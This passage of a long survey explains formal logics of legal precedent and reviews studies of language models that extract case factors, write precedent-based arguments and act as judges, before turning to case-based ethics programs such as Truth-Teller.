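In Bench-Capon's summary, the legal theorist Larry Alexander distinguished three views of how far a precedent binds later judges. On the natural model, judges consider a precedent as one factor among others but never have to follow it. On the rule model, which Alexander favoured, a precedent contains a rule that later judges must apply wherever its conditions hold, and they may not distinguish the precedent or narrow its rule. On the result model, a precedent controls only a fortiori cases, which are at least as strong for the side that won the precedent.

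None of these models fits ordinary practice well. Judges treat precedents as binding, but precedents do not bind under the natural model. Judges also distinguish precedents, which is not permitted under the rule model. Under the result model, precedents bind and can be distinguished, but each one binds very few later cases.

### Ranking reasons

The philosopher John Horty developed a fourth account, the reason model, from an idea of the legal philosopher Grant Lamond. Horty (2025) sets it out at length in the book *The Logic of Precedent*. In this model, the winner's rule contains only the factors the court gave as its reason, since these may have been enough to win, whereas the 1998 translation of cases into rules included every factor in the winner's favour.

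Let R be the winner's stated reason and L the set of all the loser's factors. The decision shows that R outweighs L. Any set of factors that includes R must then outweigh any set drawn from L. If A is a set of factors for the losing side and B a set for the winning side, the decision implies

A < B if and only if A ⊆ L and R ⊆ B.

A case base is inconsistent if its decisions together imply both A < B and B < A for some pair of sets. If the case base is consistent, a judge may decide a new case for either side, as long as the decision and its stated reason keep it consistent. If only one side can win without a contradiction, the precedents bind the judge to that result.

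Suppose a precedent had factors P1, P2 and P3 for the plaintiff and D1, D2 and D3 for the defendant, and the plaintiff won because of P3. A new case has P3, D1 and D2. If the judge found for the defendant, even by citing both D1 and D2, the decision would imply that those two factors together outweigh P3. The precedent implies the opposite, so the plaintiff must win. The result model would let the judge decide either way, because the new plaintiff lacks P1 and P2.

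If the new case has P1, P2 and D1, it is open under both models, because the earlier court did not say that P1 and P2 would have been enough without P3.

| Factors in the new case | Rule model | Reason model | Result model |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, P2, P3, D1 | plaintiff | plaintiff | plaintiff |
| P3, D1, D2 | plaintiff | plaintiff | open |
| P3, D1, D4 (a new factor) | plaintiff | open | open |
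| P1, P2, D1 | open | open | open |

The third row shows how the reason model allows distinguishing. The judge may find for the defendant because of D4, which was absent from the precedent. In effect, the judge narrows the old rule to "P3 wins unless D4 is present". The judge could not narrow it to "P3 wins unless D1 is present", because D1 was present in the precedent and the plaintiff still won. Horty's *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* proves that judges who may narrow rules within such limits can reach exactly the same decisions as judges who must respect the ranking of reasons.

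With the original six factors, there are 7 × 7 = 49 combinations in which each side has at least one factor. The precedent settles seven of them on the result model and 28 on the reason model. If a court then decided the case with P1, P2 and D1 for the defendant, the reason model would settle another 12. The other nine, such as a case with only P1 and D2, would remain open because they contain neither P3 nor D1. Bench-Capon therefore overstates the effect in writing that this second decision would settle every later case.

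In *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, Prakken proves that if a case base is consistent, a judge can check whether a precedent binds without searching all these sets for contradictions. The precedent binds if the new case contains every factor in the winner's stated reason and the other side has no factor that the earlier loser lacked. This is CATO's test for distinguishing, except that the absence of a winning factor matters only if the court relied on it. If the court relied on all the winning factors, the reason model and the result model coincide.

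### Which reason did the court give?

The reason model constrains more cases because it uses more information, and that information can be disputed. Horty does not specify how to find the reason in an old opinion. Bench-Capon suggests using the ratio decidendi, the legal term for the ground on which a court decided a case, but lawyers often disagree about what that ground was.

The wild animal cases show how much depends on this. Suppose that one court is bound by both *Pierson* and *Keeble*, and that the four features in the modellers' table are the only factors. *Pierson* then constrains the court very little. Post had no factor in his favour, so his defeat shows only that a plaintiff without possession loses when no factor favours him. *Keeble* settles the case of the decoys on common land if the judges in *Keeble* relied on Keeble's livelihood alone, but not if they also relied on his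 land.

On either reading of *Keeble*, the court in *Young* could decide for either side, because the defendant in *Young* was also earning a living and Hickeringill was not. But the court had less freedom in choosing its reason, which was that the plaintiff had not taken possession. If that alone outweighed the plaintiff's livelihood, and Keeble's livelihood alone had outweighed the same lack of possession, the two decisions contradict each other. To avoid the contradiction, the court would have to add the defendant's livelihood to its reason or read *Keeble* as depending partly on the land. So the reason model can allow a result while ruling out the explanation a judge wants to give for it.

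Some courts give several reasons for a decision, each sufficient on its own. Adam Rigoni, another philosopher working on precedent, cites a case in which the trial judge awarded a party its legal fees on three independent grounds. In *Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021) propose the obvious fix of recording one rule for each ground and ranking all of them above the loser's.

### Precedents that set the questions

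Rigoni also observed that some precedents, which he called framework precedents, matter for the test they lay down rather than for the reasons they rank. His example is *Lemon v Kurtzman* (1971), in which the United States Supreme Court struck down two states' schemes for giving public money to religious schools. The court asked whether a law has a secular purpose, whether its main effect advances or inhibits religion, and whether it entangles government with religion too closely. For decades, later judges organised such disputes around those questions, whatever the facts. In 2022 the Supreme Court said it had abandoned the test.

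If a precedent can introduce a new question, it may be a mistake to describe older cases in terms of that question. Bench-Capon points out that the opinion in *Carroll*, the 1925 case that began the automobile exception, did not mention privacy. A 1976 case stressed the need to consider it. Yet the analysis by degrees of that line of cases records *Carroll* as a victory of urgency over privacy. A later judge who treats *Carroll* as binding on that point is following the modellers, not the court, which never weighed the two.

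Bench-Capon and Atkinson take the questions from the Restatement and use them to extend the reach of precedents in trade secrets law. They object that under the reason model, any new factor for the losing side is enough to distinguish a precedent, even if it has nothing to do with the point the precedent decided. They illustrate this with six real cases in an invented order, including the one about Mason's cocktail.

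In *National Instruments*, the defendant's knowledge that the information was confidential outweighed the plaintiff's disclosure of it in negotiations. In *K and G*, the uniqueness of the plaintiff's product outweighed the fact that it could be reverse-engineered. Mason's case contains both conflicts. If the judge compares each precedent as a whole with Mason's case, neither binds. The distillery can distinguish *National Instruments* because Mason's drink could be reverse-engineered, and *K and G* because Mason disclosed his recipe in negotiations.

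Bench-Capon and Atkinson instead apply the reason model to each issue separately. *K and G* then settles whether the recipe was valuable, *National Instruments* settles whether there was a confidential relationship, and the parties contest nothing else, so Mason must win. *Boeing* also changes from open to settled.

The court in *Mason* worked somewhat like this. It cited earlier cases only on whether information that others could easily duplicate can be a trade secret, and ignored everything else about them. But as Bench-Capon and Atkinson note, the opinion suggests that Mason's security measures, not the uniqueness of his drink, answered the point about duplication. Their own list places security measures under secrecy and reverse engineering under value. If the court weighed one against the other, it mixed two categories that the method relies on keeping separate.

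Researchers disagree about whether precedents should also bind at the level of CATO's abstract factors. Suppose a court holds that questionable means outweigh a disclosure to outsiders, where the defendant had deceived the plaintiff. A later defendant has only paid a small bribe. The later plaintiff must win if the precedent ranks the abstract factor, but the case is open if it ranks only deception. Bench-Capon objected that models with such hierarchies ignore how strongly each fact supports the abstract factor. *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint* (2025) replies that some of his examples treat abstract factors as dimensions, and that van Woerkom's version of the model, which includes dimensions, avoids the criticism. Under that version, a judge could distinguish the precedent in the example by saying that a small bribe is a lesser degree of questionable means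 than deception.

### Constraint by degrees

The result model extends easily to dimensions. A precedent binds if the new case is at least as favourable to the side that won the precedent on every dimension. The reason model is harder to extend, because the court's reason may set a lower threshold than the one the facts actually met.

In Prakken's example, a taxpayer spent 30 months abroad, earned 60 per cent of her income there, and persuaded the court that her tax domicile had changed. The court said that at 60 per cent, a stay of 12 months would have been enough. A second taxpayer spent 24 months abroad and earned 75 per cent of his income there. Under the result model, a judge may still rule against him because his stay was shorter than hers. If the judge must respect the court's stated threshold, the second taxpayer wins because he exceeds both 12 months and 60 per cent.

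An early version of Horty's model with dimensions did not capture this. Even if the court's rule mentioned only the 12 months, it compared the second taxpayer's 24 months with the first one's 30 and left the case open. Horty noticed the problem and revised the model. Rigoni's version avoids it by turning positions on a dimension into factors. For example, a stay of 18 months or more might favour a change of domicile, a stay of six months or less might oppose one, and anything between might be neutral. Prakken doubts that lawyers can usually say where those points lie. His alternative requires only knowing which direction along a dimension favours which side, and he accepts that this makes it less expressive.

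In *Dimensions and Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson argue that a judge first uses the dimensions to determine which factors are present, and that precedents then rank only the factors. Precedents still matter at the first stage. In *Emery v Marcan*, for example, a court held that drawings of parts did not necessarily lose their secrecy when they were shown to a few outsiders. That ruling helps later judges decide how many disclosures count against a plaintiff, but it does not rank disclosure against other factors.

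This division keeps the logic simple and suits a question like the one in *Emery*, but it fits the tax example less well. If 12 months is enough at 60 per cent but might not be at 30, nobody can decide whether the stay was "long enough" without considering the income. A factor would have to be defined by both dimensions at once, so much of the weighing would happen before anyone used the precedents to rank anything.

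### When the precedents already conflict

The reason model tells judges to keep the case base consistent, which is no help if it is inconsistent to begin with. Any large body of decisions probably is. Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (2022) takes up a suggestion of Horty's, that judges should add no new inconsistency. If inc(Γ) is the set of conflicting pairs in case base Γ, a judge may add decision c only if

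inc(Γ ∪ {c}) ⊆ inc(Γ).

Suppose factors P1 and P2 favor the plaintiff, and D1 and D2 favor the defendant. In one case with P1, P2 and D1, the court found for the plaintiff because of P1, which ranks P1 above D1. In another with P1, D1 and D2, the court found for the defendant because of D1, which ranks D1 above P1. A new case has all four factors. The judge may find for the defendant because of D1 and D2 together, or for the plaintiff because of P1 and P2 together, but may not find for the defendant because of D1 alone. That would rank D1 above P1 and P2 combined, which creates a new conflict with the first decision, since the second ranked D1 above P1 only.

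Canavotto proves that a judge always has at least one permitted decision and is never obliged to decide for both sides. She also shows how to check a proposed decision without comparing every pair of sets. With CATO's 148 cases, this takes at most 296 comparisons.

This prevents one bad decision from undermining the rest, but it treats the conflicting precedents as equally strong. Lawyers would usually ask which court was higher and which decision came later. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) includes the dates of cases and the hierarchy of courts in its logic, so when a case is governed by one precedent for each side, the judge may have grounds for following one of them.

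### Hard and less hard cases

So far a case has been either settled or open, but some open cases give a judge more guidance than others. *Hardness of case-based decisions* (Zheng, Grossi and Verheij, 2021) measures how hard a case is. It ranks the precedents, so that a landmark ruling, for example, can count for more than an ordinary one, and then grades the arguments for the two possible answers by the precedents that match the situation. An argument is conclusive if every matching precedent supports it, presumptive if a top-ranked one does but not all do, coherent if only lower-ranked ones do, and incoherent if none does. An issue is easier the further apart its two arguments are on this four-grade scale.

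| What the matching precedents decided | Arguments for the two answers | Steps apart |
|---|---|---|
| All gave the same answer | conclusive, incoherent | 3 |
| A top-ranked one gave an answer, none disagreed, some left the question open | presumptive, incoherent | 2 |
| They disagree, and only one answer has top-ranked support | presumptive, coherent | 1 |
| Only lower-ranked ones gave an answer, and they agree | coherent, incoherent | 1 |
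| They disagree, and both answers have top-ranked support | presumptive, presumptive | 0 |
| Only lower-ranked ones gave an answer, and they disagree | coherent, coherent | 0 |
| None gave an answer, or none matches | incoherent, incoherent | 0 |

Zheng and colleagues apply this scale to a sequence of cases that Berman and Hafner had studied, and show that the same issue becomes easier or harder as courts decide more cases. The scale measures only how much precedents help, so the two sides of a dispute that no court has considered are zero steps apart, even if every judge would decide it the same way, perhaps because they all share the value at stake.

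### Where values enter

The reason model ranks reasons without explaining why one outweighs another. Bench-Capon and Atkinson noted in 2021 that nobody had yet worked out a formal account of how precedent constrains judges when values are included. In *Values in legal case-based reasoning*, Prakken and Sartor (2018) distinguish which rulings the precedents allow from where a judge's preferences come from when the precedents allow a ruling for either side. They address the second question by comparing the sets of values that the two rulings would promote.

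In Bench-Capon and Sartor's theories, that preference comes from the precedents themselves. If P1, P2 and P3 all promote productivity and D1, D2 and D3 all promote less litigation, the case won because of P3 shows that productivity is preferred to less litigation. The plaintiff should therefore also win with P1 and P2 against D1. That one precedent settles all 49 combinations, compared with 28 under the reason model and seven under the result model.

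The 21 extra answers depend on the claim that P1 and P2 serve the same purpose as P3, and to the same degree. No court decided that, so a judge who finds for the defendant in one of those cases contradicts the theory but does not contradict any precedent.

There is a good argument against extending precedents like this. The earlier court heard argument about P3, and the parties to later disputes could plan around what it said about P3. Bench-Capon similarly objects that broadening a rule is unjustified until judges endorse the change in an actual case. An inferred value preference can extend a precedent even further, because it can govern a case that has none of the winner's factors, like that of the villagers restocking their river. The duty to follow precedent also does not cover the values that a reader infers from a decision.

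The opposing argument is that the judge still has to decide the open case, and the strict models permit either result without guiding the choice. If the judge may not use the values that seem to explain earlier decisions, the likely alternative is the judge's own values, which the parties have less chance to predict or dispute. It would also be somewhat unfair to protect Keeble because his work supplied the market but refuse the villagers, whose work does the same, merely because nobody paid them.

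Both arguments are sound if they concern different kinds of authority. An inferred value preference can persuade a judge, as a ruling from another country can, but it should not bind the judge as a ruling from a higher court does. The villagers' lawyer can fairly tell the judge that *Keeble* supports the villagers, but not that it requires a ruling in their favor.

This fits Horty's picture of the common law, in which each court adds to a shared ranking of reasons as it responds to the circumstances before it. Judges bring their own values to open cases, and their decisions then limit later judges, so the result depends on which judge decides first. If a judge who cares most about certainty decides the case with P1, P2 and D1 for the defendant because of D1, a later judge who cares more about productivity must follow that ranking in 12 of the 21 combinations that were open before.

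A program that applies precedents should therefore report both who should win and whether precedent forces that result. The plaintiff should win the case with P3, D1 and D2, and a judge who disagrees has misapplied the precedent. On the value theory, the plaintiff should also win the case with P1, P2 and D1, but a judge who disagrees there may simply have a different view of what P1 and P2 are worth.

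## Language models as advocates and judges working from precedents

HYPO, CATO and IBP all needed a person to read the cases first and list what mattered in them. Large language models can work directly from the text of a case. They can also write the arguments and name a winner, so one model could in principle serve as analyst, advocate and judge. Researchers have mostly tested these roles separately, and their tests of the first two have relied heavily on CATO's trade secret factors.

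### Reading factors from text

In the 2000s, Brüninghaus and Ashley built SMILE, a program that learned to find CATO's factors in written summaries of cases and passed them to IBP, which predicted the outcome. IBP did well with factors that people had listed, but SMILE was much weaker at finding factors in text, probably partly because it had too few examples to learn from. *Computer-Assisted Creation of Boolean Search Rules for Text Classification* (2021) describes a collection of 172 cases, used for HYPO, CATO, SMILE and VJAP, that legal experts had labelled with 26 factors. If a factor occurs in only ten of those cases, a program has very few sentences to learn it from.

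A language model can work from a definition in the prompt. Ashley (2026), in *Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation*, reviews projects from his Pittsburgh laboratory and reports that, with suitable prompts, models can identify both factors and their magnitudes. Magnitudes restore distinctions that CATO dropped, such as the difference between disclosing a trade secret to seven outsiders and disclosing it to 100. Ashley calls the older knowledge-based programs passé, but he still uses their forms of argument to structure the prompts.

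Models can also help write the list of factors. In *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* (2024), a model looked for factors in case texts without being given any, and a person helped refine the results. The new factors predicted outcomes moderately well, but less well than expert-defined ones. This method could save a lot of work in areas of law that have no list, where scholars now read hundreds of cases to make one.

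*Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) looks for all 26 trade secret factors inside three small open models. The researchers use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, and predict from a few of these features whether a text describes a given factor. They have not yet tried larger models or full court opinions, where the parties dispute the facts and the evidence is scattered. They suggest the method could help explain errors, such as confusing a product that could be reverse-engineered with one that has been.

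A consistency rule would catch only one of the two errors. If a list says that the defendant reverse-engineered the product but not that the product could be reverse-engineered, the list is probably wrong. The rule would miss the opposite error, where the list says only that the product could be reverse-engineered when the defendant actually did it, because most products that could be reverse-engineered never are.

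HYPO and CATO have no way to check a factor against the text. *ANGELIC Secrets* partly addresses this by modelling the underlying facts, but someone still has to extract them. Some readings are also open to argument, such as whether the payments in *Motorola* were bribes. A language model that has the case summary can at least write the students' argument that the payments were ordinary.

### Writing three-part arguments

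In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) asked eight models for three-part arguments like HYPO's. Each model received an invented current case and two invented precedents, each described by about a dozen factors. Another model, GPT-4.1, then listed the factors each argument attributed to each case, so that the researchers could compare them with those in the original cases.

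When both sides could argue from the precedents, the models invented few factors. GPT-4o's false attributions equalled 0.4 per cent of the number of factors supplied, and no model's exceeded 10 per cent. The share of supplied factors that the models used varied more, from 42 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 85 per cent for GPT-4o.

The first score makes models that cite few factors look more accurate than they are, because it divides the number of false attributions by the number of factors supplied rather than the number cited. GPT-4o-mini's error rate was 3 per cent on this score, but it cited few factors, and about one in 15 of its citations was false. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, about one in eight citations was false.

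Checking each cited factor against the list of factors for that case would catch all these errors, as long as the list is right. Unused factors are just as easy to find, but leaving one out is not always a mistake. For example, a lawyer distinguishing *Boeing* from Mason's cocktail case should not mention that Mason's drink was unique. CATO's test for distinctions identifies factors that should be left out, and its hierarchy can help show which of the other omissions are serious.

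The models did worst when they should have written nothing. In 30 sets of cases, the current case shared no factor with either precedent, and the prompt included an instruction to stop if the models found nothing in common. GPT-4o stopped in 87 per cent of these sets, QwQ-32B in 57 per cent, Llama 4 Maverick in 50 per cent, a version of DeepSeek-R1 in 23 per cent and Llama 3 70B in 3 per cent. The other three models never stopped.

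Zhang and Ashley (2025), in *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion*, tried to fix this by adding two more roles, each played by a language model. A "factor analyst" compares the draft with the lists of factors and can order the writer to stop. An "argument polisher" suggests improvements, and the writer may revise once.

They tested this on 90 sets with no shared factors and 90 "mismatched" sets, in which the precedents each side was meant to cite had been won by the opposing side. In one mismatched example, the plaintiff has a confidentiality agreement, but the defendant won the precedent with such an agreement. The precedent that a plaintiff won shares only the agreement's vagueness with the current case, which hurts the plaintiff. The table shows how often each model correctly stopped.

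| Model | Mismatched, one model | Mismatched, with added roles | No shared factors, one model | No shared factors, with added roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 73% | 0% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 92% | 0% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 88% | 6% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 92% | 0% | 42% |

The added roles also made the models use more of the factors when a real argument was available. The share GPT-4o-mini used rose from 77 to 89 per cent. The factor analyst probably seldom stopped a good argument by mistake, since doing so would have lowered that figure.

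In the first study, GPT-4o abstained in 87 per cent of the sets without shared factors. In the second, it abstained in none of them, even when used as a single model with a more detailed prompt that told it to abstain. The second study used shorter lists of factors and different prompts. Such a large change suggests that these percentages depend as much on the test as on the model.

HYPO would have stopped every time, because no precedent in these sets meets its conditions for an opening point. The factor analyst's instructions include a looser version of this rule in English. A few lines of ordinary code would apply the strict version without error.

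HYPO's rule can be too strict, because a checker would need CATO's hierarchy to allow a comparison between a bribery case and a deception case. The models should still have stopped when told to, but a lawyer might find some merit in some of the arguments they wrote.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. A newer test, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), uses excerpts from real American opinions. Each excerpt cites an earlier case, and the model has to choose what that case held from five options. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, the researchers removed the right answer and made "none of these" correct. This design is better because a model that always chose "none of these" would be right only 31 per cent of the time. HYPO's rule would not help with this test, since nobody has listed factors for the excerpts.

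### Judging which differences matter

Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, turned CATO's hierarchy into a test with exact answers. They generated pairs of cases with four factors each and set 253 questions for each of three tasks. The first task was to list the distinctions between the cases. The second was to say whether a particular distinction could be emphasised and whether it could be downplayed. The third was to list every significant distinction, meaning one that could be emphasised but not downplayed. An ordinary program applied the same rules to produce the answer key.

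All six models got every question in the first task right. Their scores fell on the second task and fell much further on the third. The researchers call this last drop a collapse, but the third task gave no credit for a partly correct list. The one example the paper traces has four distinctions. The last column of the table shows roughly how often a model would get all four right if it judged each one as well as in the second task and its errors were independent.

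| Model | One distinction | Full list | Full list, rough expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | at most 34% | 72% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 79% | 34% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% | 11% | 18% |

Strict marking therefore explains most of Qwen3's fall. It does not explain GPT-5's, so GPT-5 does seem to have had trouble combining the steps.

The paper's title refers to the finding that models wrote more reasoning before wrong answers than before right ones. On the second task, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens (pieces of text) when it was wrong and 3,081 when it was right. Models probably reason longer on hard questions and get more of them wrong, so this is not evidence that longer reasoning causes mistakes. Reasoning clearly helped Qwen3. The version without it scored zero on the third task and 30 per cent on the second, where guessing among the four possible answers would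 score about 25.

In one case, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrongly called a difference between the precedent and the current case significant. The defendant had won the precedent, and the plaintiff in the current case had an extra strength, that the two companies' products were identical. The model failed to account for the fact that the plaintiff in the precedent could prove invasive techniques, which supported one of the same legal issues, so the defendant could downplay the difference.

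The program that generated the answer key would catch any error of this kind, so once the factors are listed, there is little reason to ask a language model to search the hierarchy. But the program can't check whether the definition of "significant" is good. Under the test's definition, a distinction is not significant if it can be downplayed on any issue. This would exclude the lack of restricted materials in Mason's case, although the distillery's lawyer would be right to press it on the issue of improper means.

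These versions date from mid-2025. Models have become much better at exact, many-step reasoning since then, so current ones would probably do far better.

### Deciding an appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. They varied whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent, which made four versions of the case. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had designed the experiment, and 31 American federal judges and a group of law students had already taken part in it.

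Precedent strongly affected the decisions of GPT-4o and the students, but sympathy did not. Sympathy did influence the judges, and precedent had less effect on them. Tech.co's press account, *Study: AI Judges Influenced by Legal Precedent, Not Sympathy*, reports that GPT-4o decided in line with precedent over 90 per cent of the time and the students 85 per cent. It also reports that sympathy swayed the judges 65 per cent of the time, but does not make clear what that percentage measures.

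The comparison with judges is based on only 31 judges, split across four versions in groups of about eight, so one judge changing sides moves a group's result by about 13 percentage points. An experiment this small can detect a large effect of sympathy but can easily miss a moderate effect of precedent.

*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, describes their attempts to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it outright to consider sympathy. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The summary concludes that this formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture, but a few failed prompts on one model can't establish that.

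In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described a second experiment, in which human judges and OpenAI's GPT decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. They followed the law somewhat more often when it was a firm rule than when it was a flexible standard, though the difference was not statistically significant. GPT applied the governing law consistently and without mistakes in both situations.

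Posner sees a weakness in this consistency, because law students also apply the law rigidly and few people would want students as judges. His argument depends on experienced judges having good reasons to depart from the law. They may have such reasons, but neither experiment measured whether the departures were wise, and some in the second were errors.

Whether ignoring sympathy is a failure depends on how far the precedents bind. If they force a result, a judge who lets sympathy change it has misapplied them, an error that Horty's reason model would detect. If they leave the case open, a sympathetic fact may involve a value that deserves weight, such as mercy. A factor-based program would ignore that fact, as GPT-4o did, unless an analyst had put it on its list of factors. No structure in HYPO or CATO indicates that the fact belongs on the list.

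Models in other roles do respond to appeals to sympathy. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) used language models to simulate jurors with varied profiles in controversial criminal cases where defendants made emotional statements. The simulated jurors held on to their first impressions, and their ideology and affinity with the defendant influenced their decisions. A statement could help or hurt the defendant. The researchers assigned the jurors' profiles, so the models may partly have been acting out those roles. Even so, GPT-4o's performance as an appeal judge does not show that language models in general are immune to sympathy.

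Another way to evaluate a model judge is to compare its decisions with the average of many human ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) did this for criminal sentences and found that every model tested came closer to the judges' average than the judges did. The researchers suggest that well-prompted models may therefore sentence more accurately. But closeness to the average measures how typical a sentence is. A program that always imposed the average sentence would score perfectly, even when the average was too harsh, and a judge who noticed something important about a defendant would score worse for acting on it.

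The average also hides which values produced it. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner discusses an old dispute over whether a contract is a promise that is wrong to break, or gives each party an option to perform or pay compensation. Models differ on this, and Rizner, who works for a legal technology company, argues that choosing a model has become an exercise of legal judgement. A firm that switches suppliers could change the priorities behind its legal advice without anyone deciding to.

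Bench-Capon and Sartor's method could reveal such a difference. An analyst could treat each model's answers as a case base and infer the value preferences that explain them. This would show a lawyer where two models differ, but not which is right. The usual weakness would remain, since the analyst decides which value each factor promotes.

### Persuasion and the order of argument

A judge ought to respond to good arguments without simply siding with the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, test whether language models do this. They took 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Some models wrote arguments of varying quality for each side, and other models decided the cases. A judge model is persuadable if its decision changes when a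 strong advocate replaces a weak one and the law and facts stay the same.

Suttle and Lillis used three jurisdictions because models have learned more about American law than Irish law, and might be harder to persuade when they already have an answer. They also swapped the order of the arguments, and ran trials in which the judge model was given only one side's argument. How persuadable a model appeared depended on whether it faced one advocate or two. This matters because most earlier research used a single persuader. Suttle and Lillis note that some of that research found that larger models and models that reason at length are harder to persuade.

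Fifteen cases is a small sample, and a dissent is an imperfect sign of a hard question. Judges may disagree because the precedents leave the case open or because one of them misread a precedent. The summaries could also bias the decisions, since OpenAI's o1 wrote the English and Irish ones from the full opinions, which revealed who won. The factor lists used to test IBP and CATE have the same problem.

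Factors offer some protection against undue persuasion. HYPO and CATO compare sets of factors, which have no order, so the result is the same whichever side goes first. A program that compares only factors and precedents will also treat two briefs alike if they cite the same ones, even if one is better written. A checker could reduce both briefs to their factors and precedents, have the model decide again, and flag the case if the winner changes.

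Removing the style from arguments would not help a party whose advocate missed the best argument. *Strategic Persuasion with Trait-Conditioned Multi-Agent Systems for Iterative Legal Argumentation* (2026) simulated a courtroom and found that teams of model advocates with varied traits were more persuasive than uniform teams. If a varied team wins because it produces more arguments, it would keep that advantage after the style is removed. CATO could find some of the precedents and distinctions the weaker side missed, but it could not supply an argument that depends on a factor missing from its list, such as malice in the wild animal cases.

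### Whether the stated reasons did the work

A language model can always produce an opinion to go with its decision. In his lecture, Posner called this an obstacle to AI judges, because the reasons in the opinion may not be what led to the decision. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), an audit of models' written legal reasoning, warns that a citation is not sufficient evidence that a model relied on the authority it cites.

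A program using the reason model can check whether a language model's stated reason is consistent with the precedents, but not whether that reason led to the decision. The language model, like a human judge, could pick the winner because of something irrelevant, such as the order of the briefs, and still pass the check by finding a reason afterwards that fits the precedents.

With a model, however, researchers can change one thing and run the case again. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) does this for requests that a model must approve or deny under a written policy. The researchers show the model the same past cases marked as approved, denied or left unmarked, to separate the effect of the outcomes from that of the facts. They also substitute past cases chosen for a different request. If a model follows precedent as a lawyer would, the outcomes of past cases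 should matter more when their facts resemble those of the request.

In a control test, the model looked up past cases and found none. It then approved 53.6 per cent of requests, compared with 55.6 per cent when there was no lookup. The empty lookup had no clear effect, but the margin of error was wide enough to allow a drop of 13 percentage points. Measuring how a precedent influences a model's decisions therefore takes many repeated runs.

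A stricter safeguard would be to have the model translate its argument into logic and let a conventional program check each step. *Know Your Limits* compares such approaches on questions about contracts, using five models and the logic solver Z3. The researchers found that many inferences a lawyer would accept do not follow strictly from the text, because they depend on unstated assumptions. The patient who argued that a hospital doctor implicitly promises careful treatment was relying on such an assumption. A strict checker would reject her argument until someone added the assumption as a premise, and the doctor could then dispute it.

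## Using precedents for value conflicts outside the courts

People reason from cases in ethics as well as in law. Casuistry, the practice of settling a moral problem by comparing it with clearer ones, flourished among theologians until the 17th century. It then fell out of favor because a clever casuist could excuse almost anything. In 1988 Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin published a history defending it. Toulmin had earlier used the law courts to show that rules have exceptions. Medical ethicists were also returning to casuistry, and Ashley and his student Bruce McLaren saw a use for case comparison in ethics.

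### Dilemmas about telling the truth

*Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes a program that compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. A person first describes each dilemma in a fixed format, listing the people involved, their relationships, the possible actions and the reasons for each action. Every reason falls under fairness, truthfulness, producing benefit or avoiding harm.

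In one dilemma, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to admit that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction his client needs. In another, Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, discovers mid-season that the star player is three months too old and must decide whether to report the player.

Truth-Teller begins by matching reasons. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and the teams playing against Terry's have a right to a game that follows the rules. Both reasons concern fairness, so the program matches them, much as CATO matches two factors that support the same abstract factor. Terry's wish to set children an example of honesty has no match. The program then adjusts the strength of the reasons. Fairness counts for more in Victor's case because a client relies on a lawyer more than rival players rely on a coach. Finally, it selects the points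 worth making and writes them up. For this pair, it argues both ways about who has the stronger case for honesty. Victor has the stronger duty of fairness, but Terry would gain less by keeping quiet and has no selfish reason for being honest, whereas Victor might hope to earn goodwill.

The program treats one reason as stronger than another if more is at stake, or if it ranks higher on trust, duty, altruism or principle and lower on none of them. (HYPO ranked security precautions in a similar way.) When the stakes of two dilemmas differ greatly, the program treats them as hard to compare. For example, it treats Victor's dilemma as hard to compare with that of Josh, whom a murderer has asked for the address of his next intended victim.

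The descriptions contain no verdicts, so Terry's dilemma can't serve as a precedent for Victor's, and the program has no decisions from which to infer that fairness outweighs benefit.

Five ethicists graded 20 of the program's comparisons, mixed with two that people had written, without knowing which were which. On scales from 1 to 10, the program averaged 6.3 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context. The human texts averaged 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8, although two of the program's texts scored higher than one of the human texts on all three scales. Two human texts are too few to measure the gap, particularly as they dealt with different pairs of cases. One of the five graders was Carson Strong, whose method of comparing cases had helped inspire the work.

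Several graders objected that the program never generated "what if" questions, which HYPO could do. They also questioned some of its matches. One doubted that improving one's professional status and making money belonged together as "producing benefit", an objection that could also be made against CATO's hierarchy.

### Engineers and their code

McLaren's next program, SIROCCO, used decided cases from engineering ethics. The cases came from America's National Society of Professional Engineers, which has a review board that publishes opinions on how the society's code of ethics applies.

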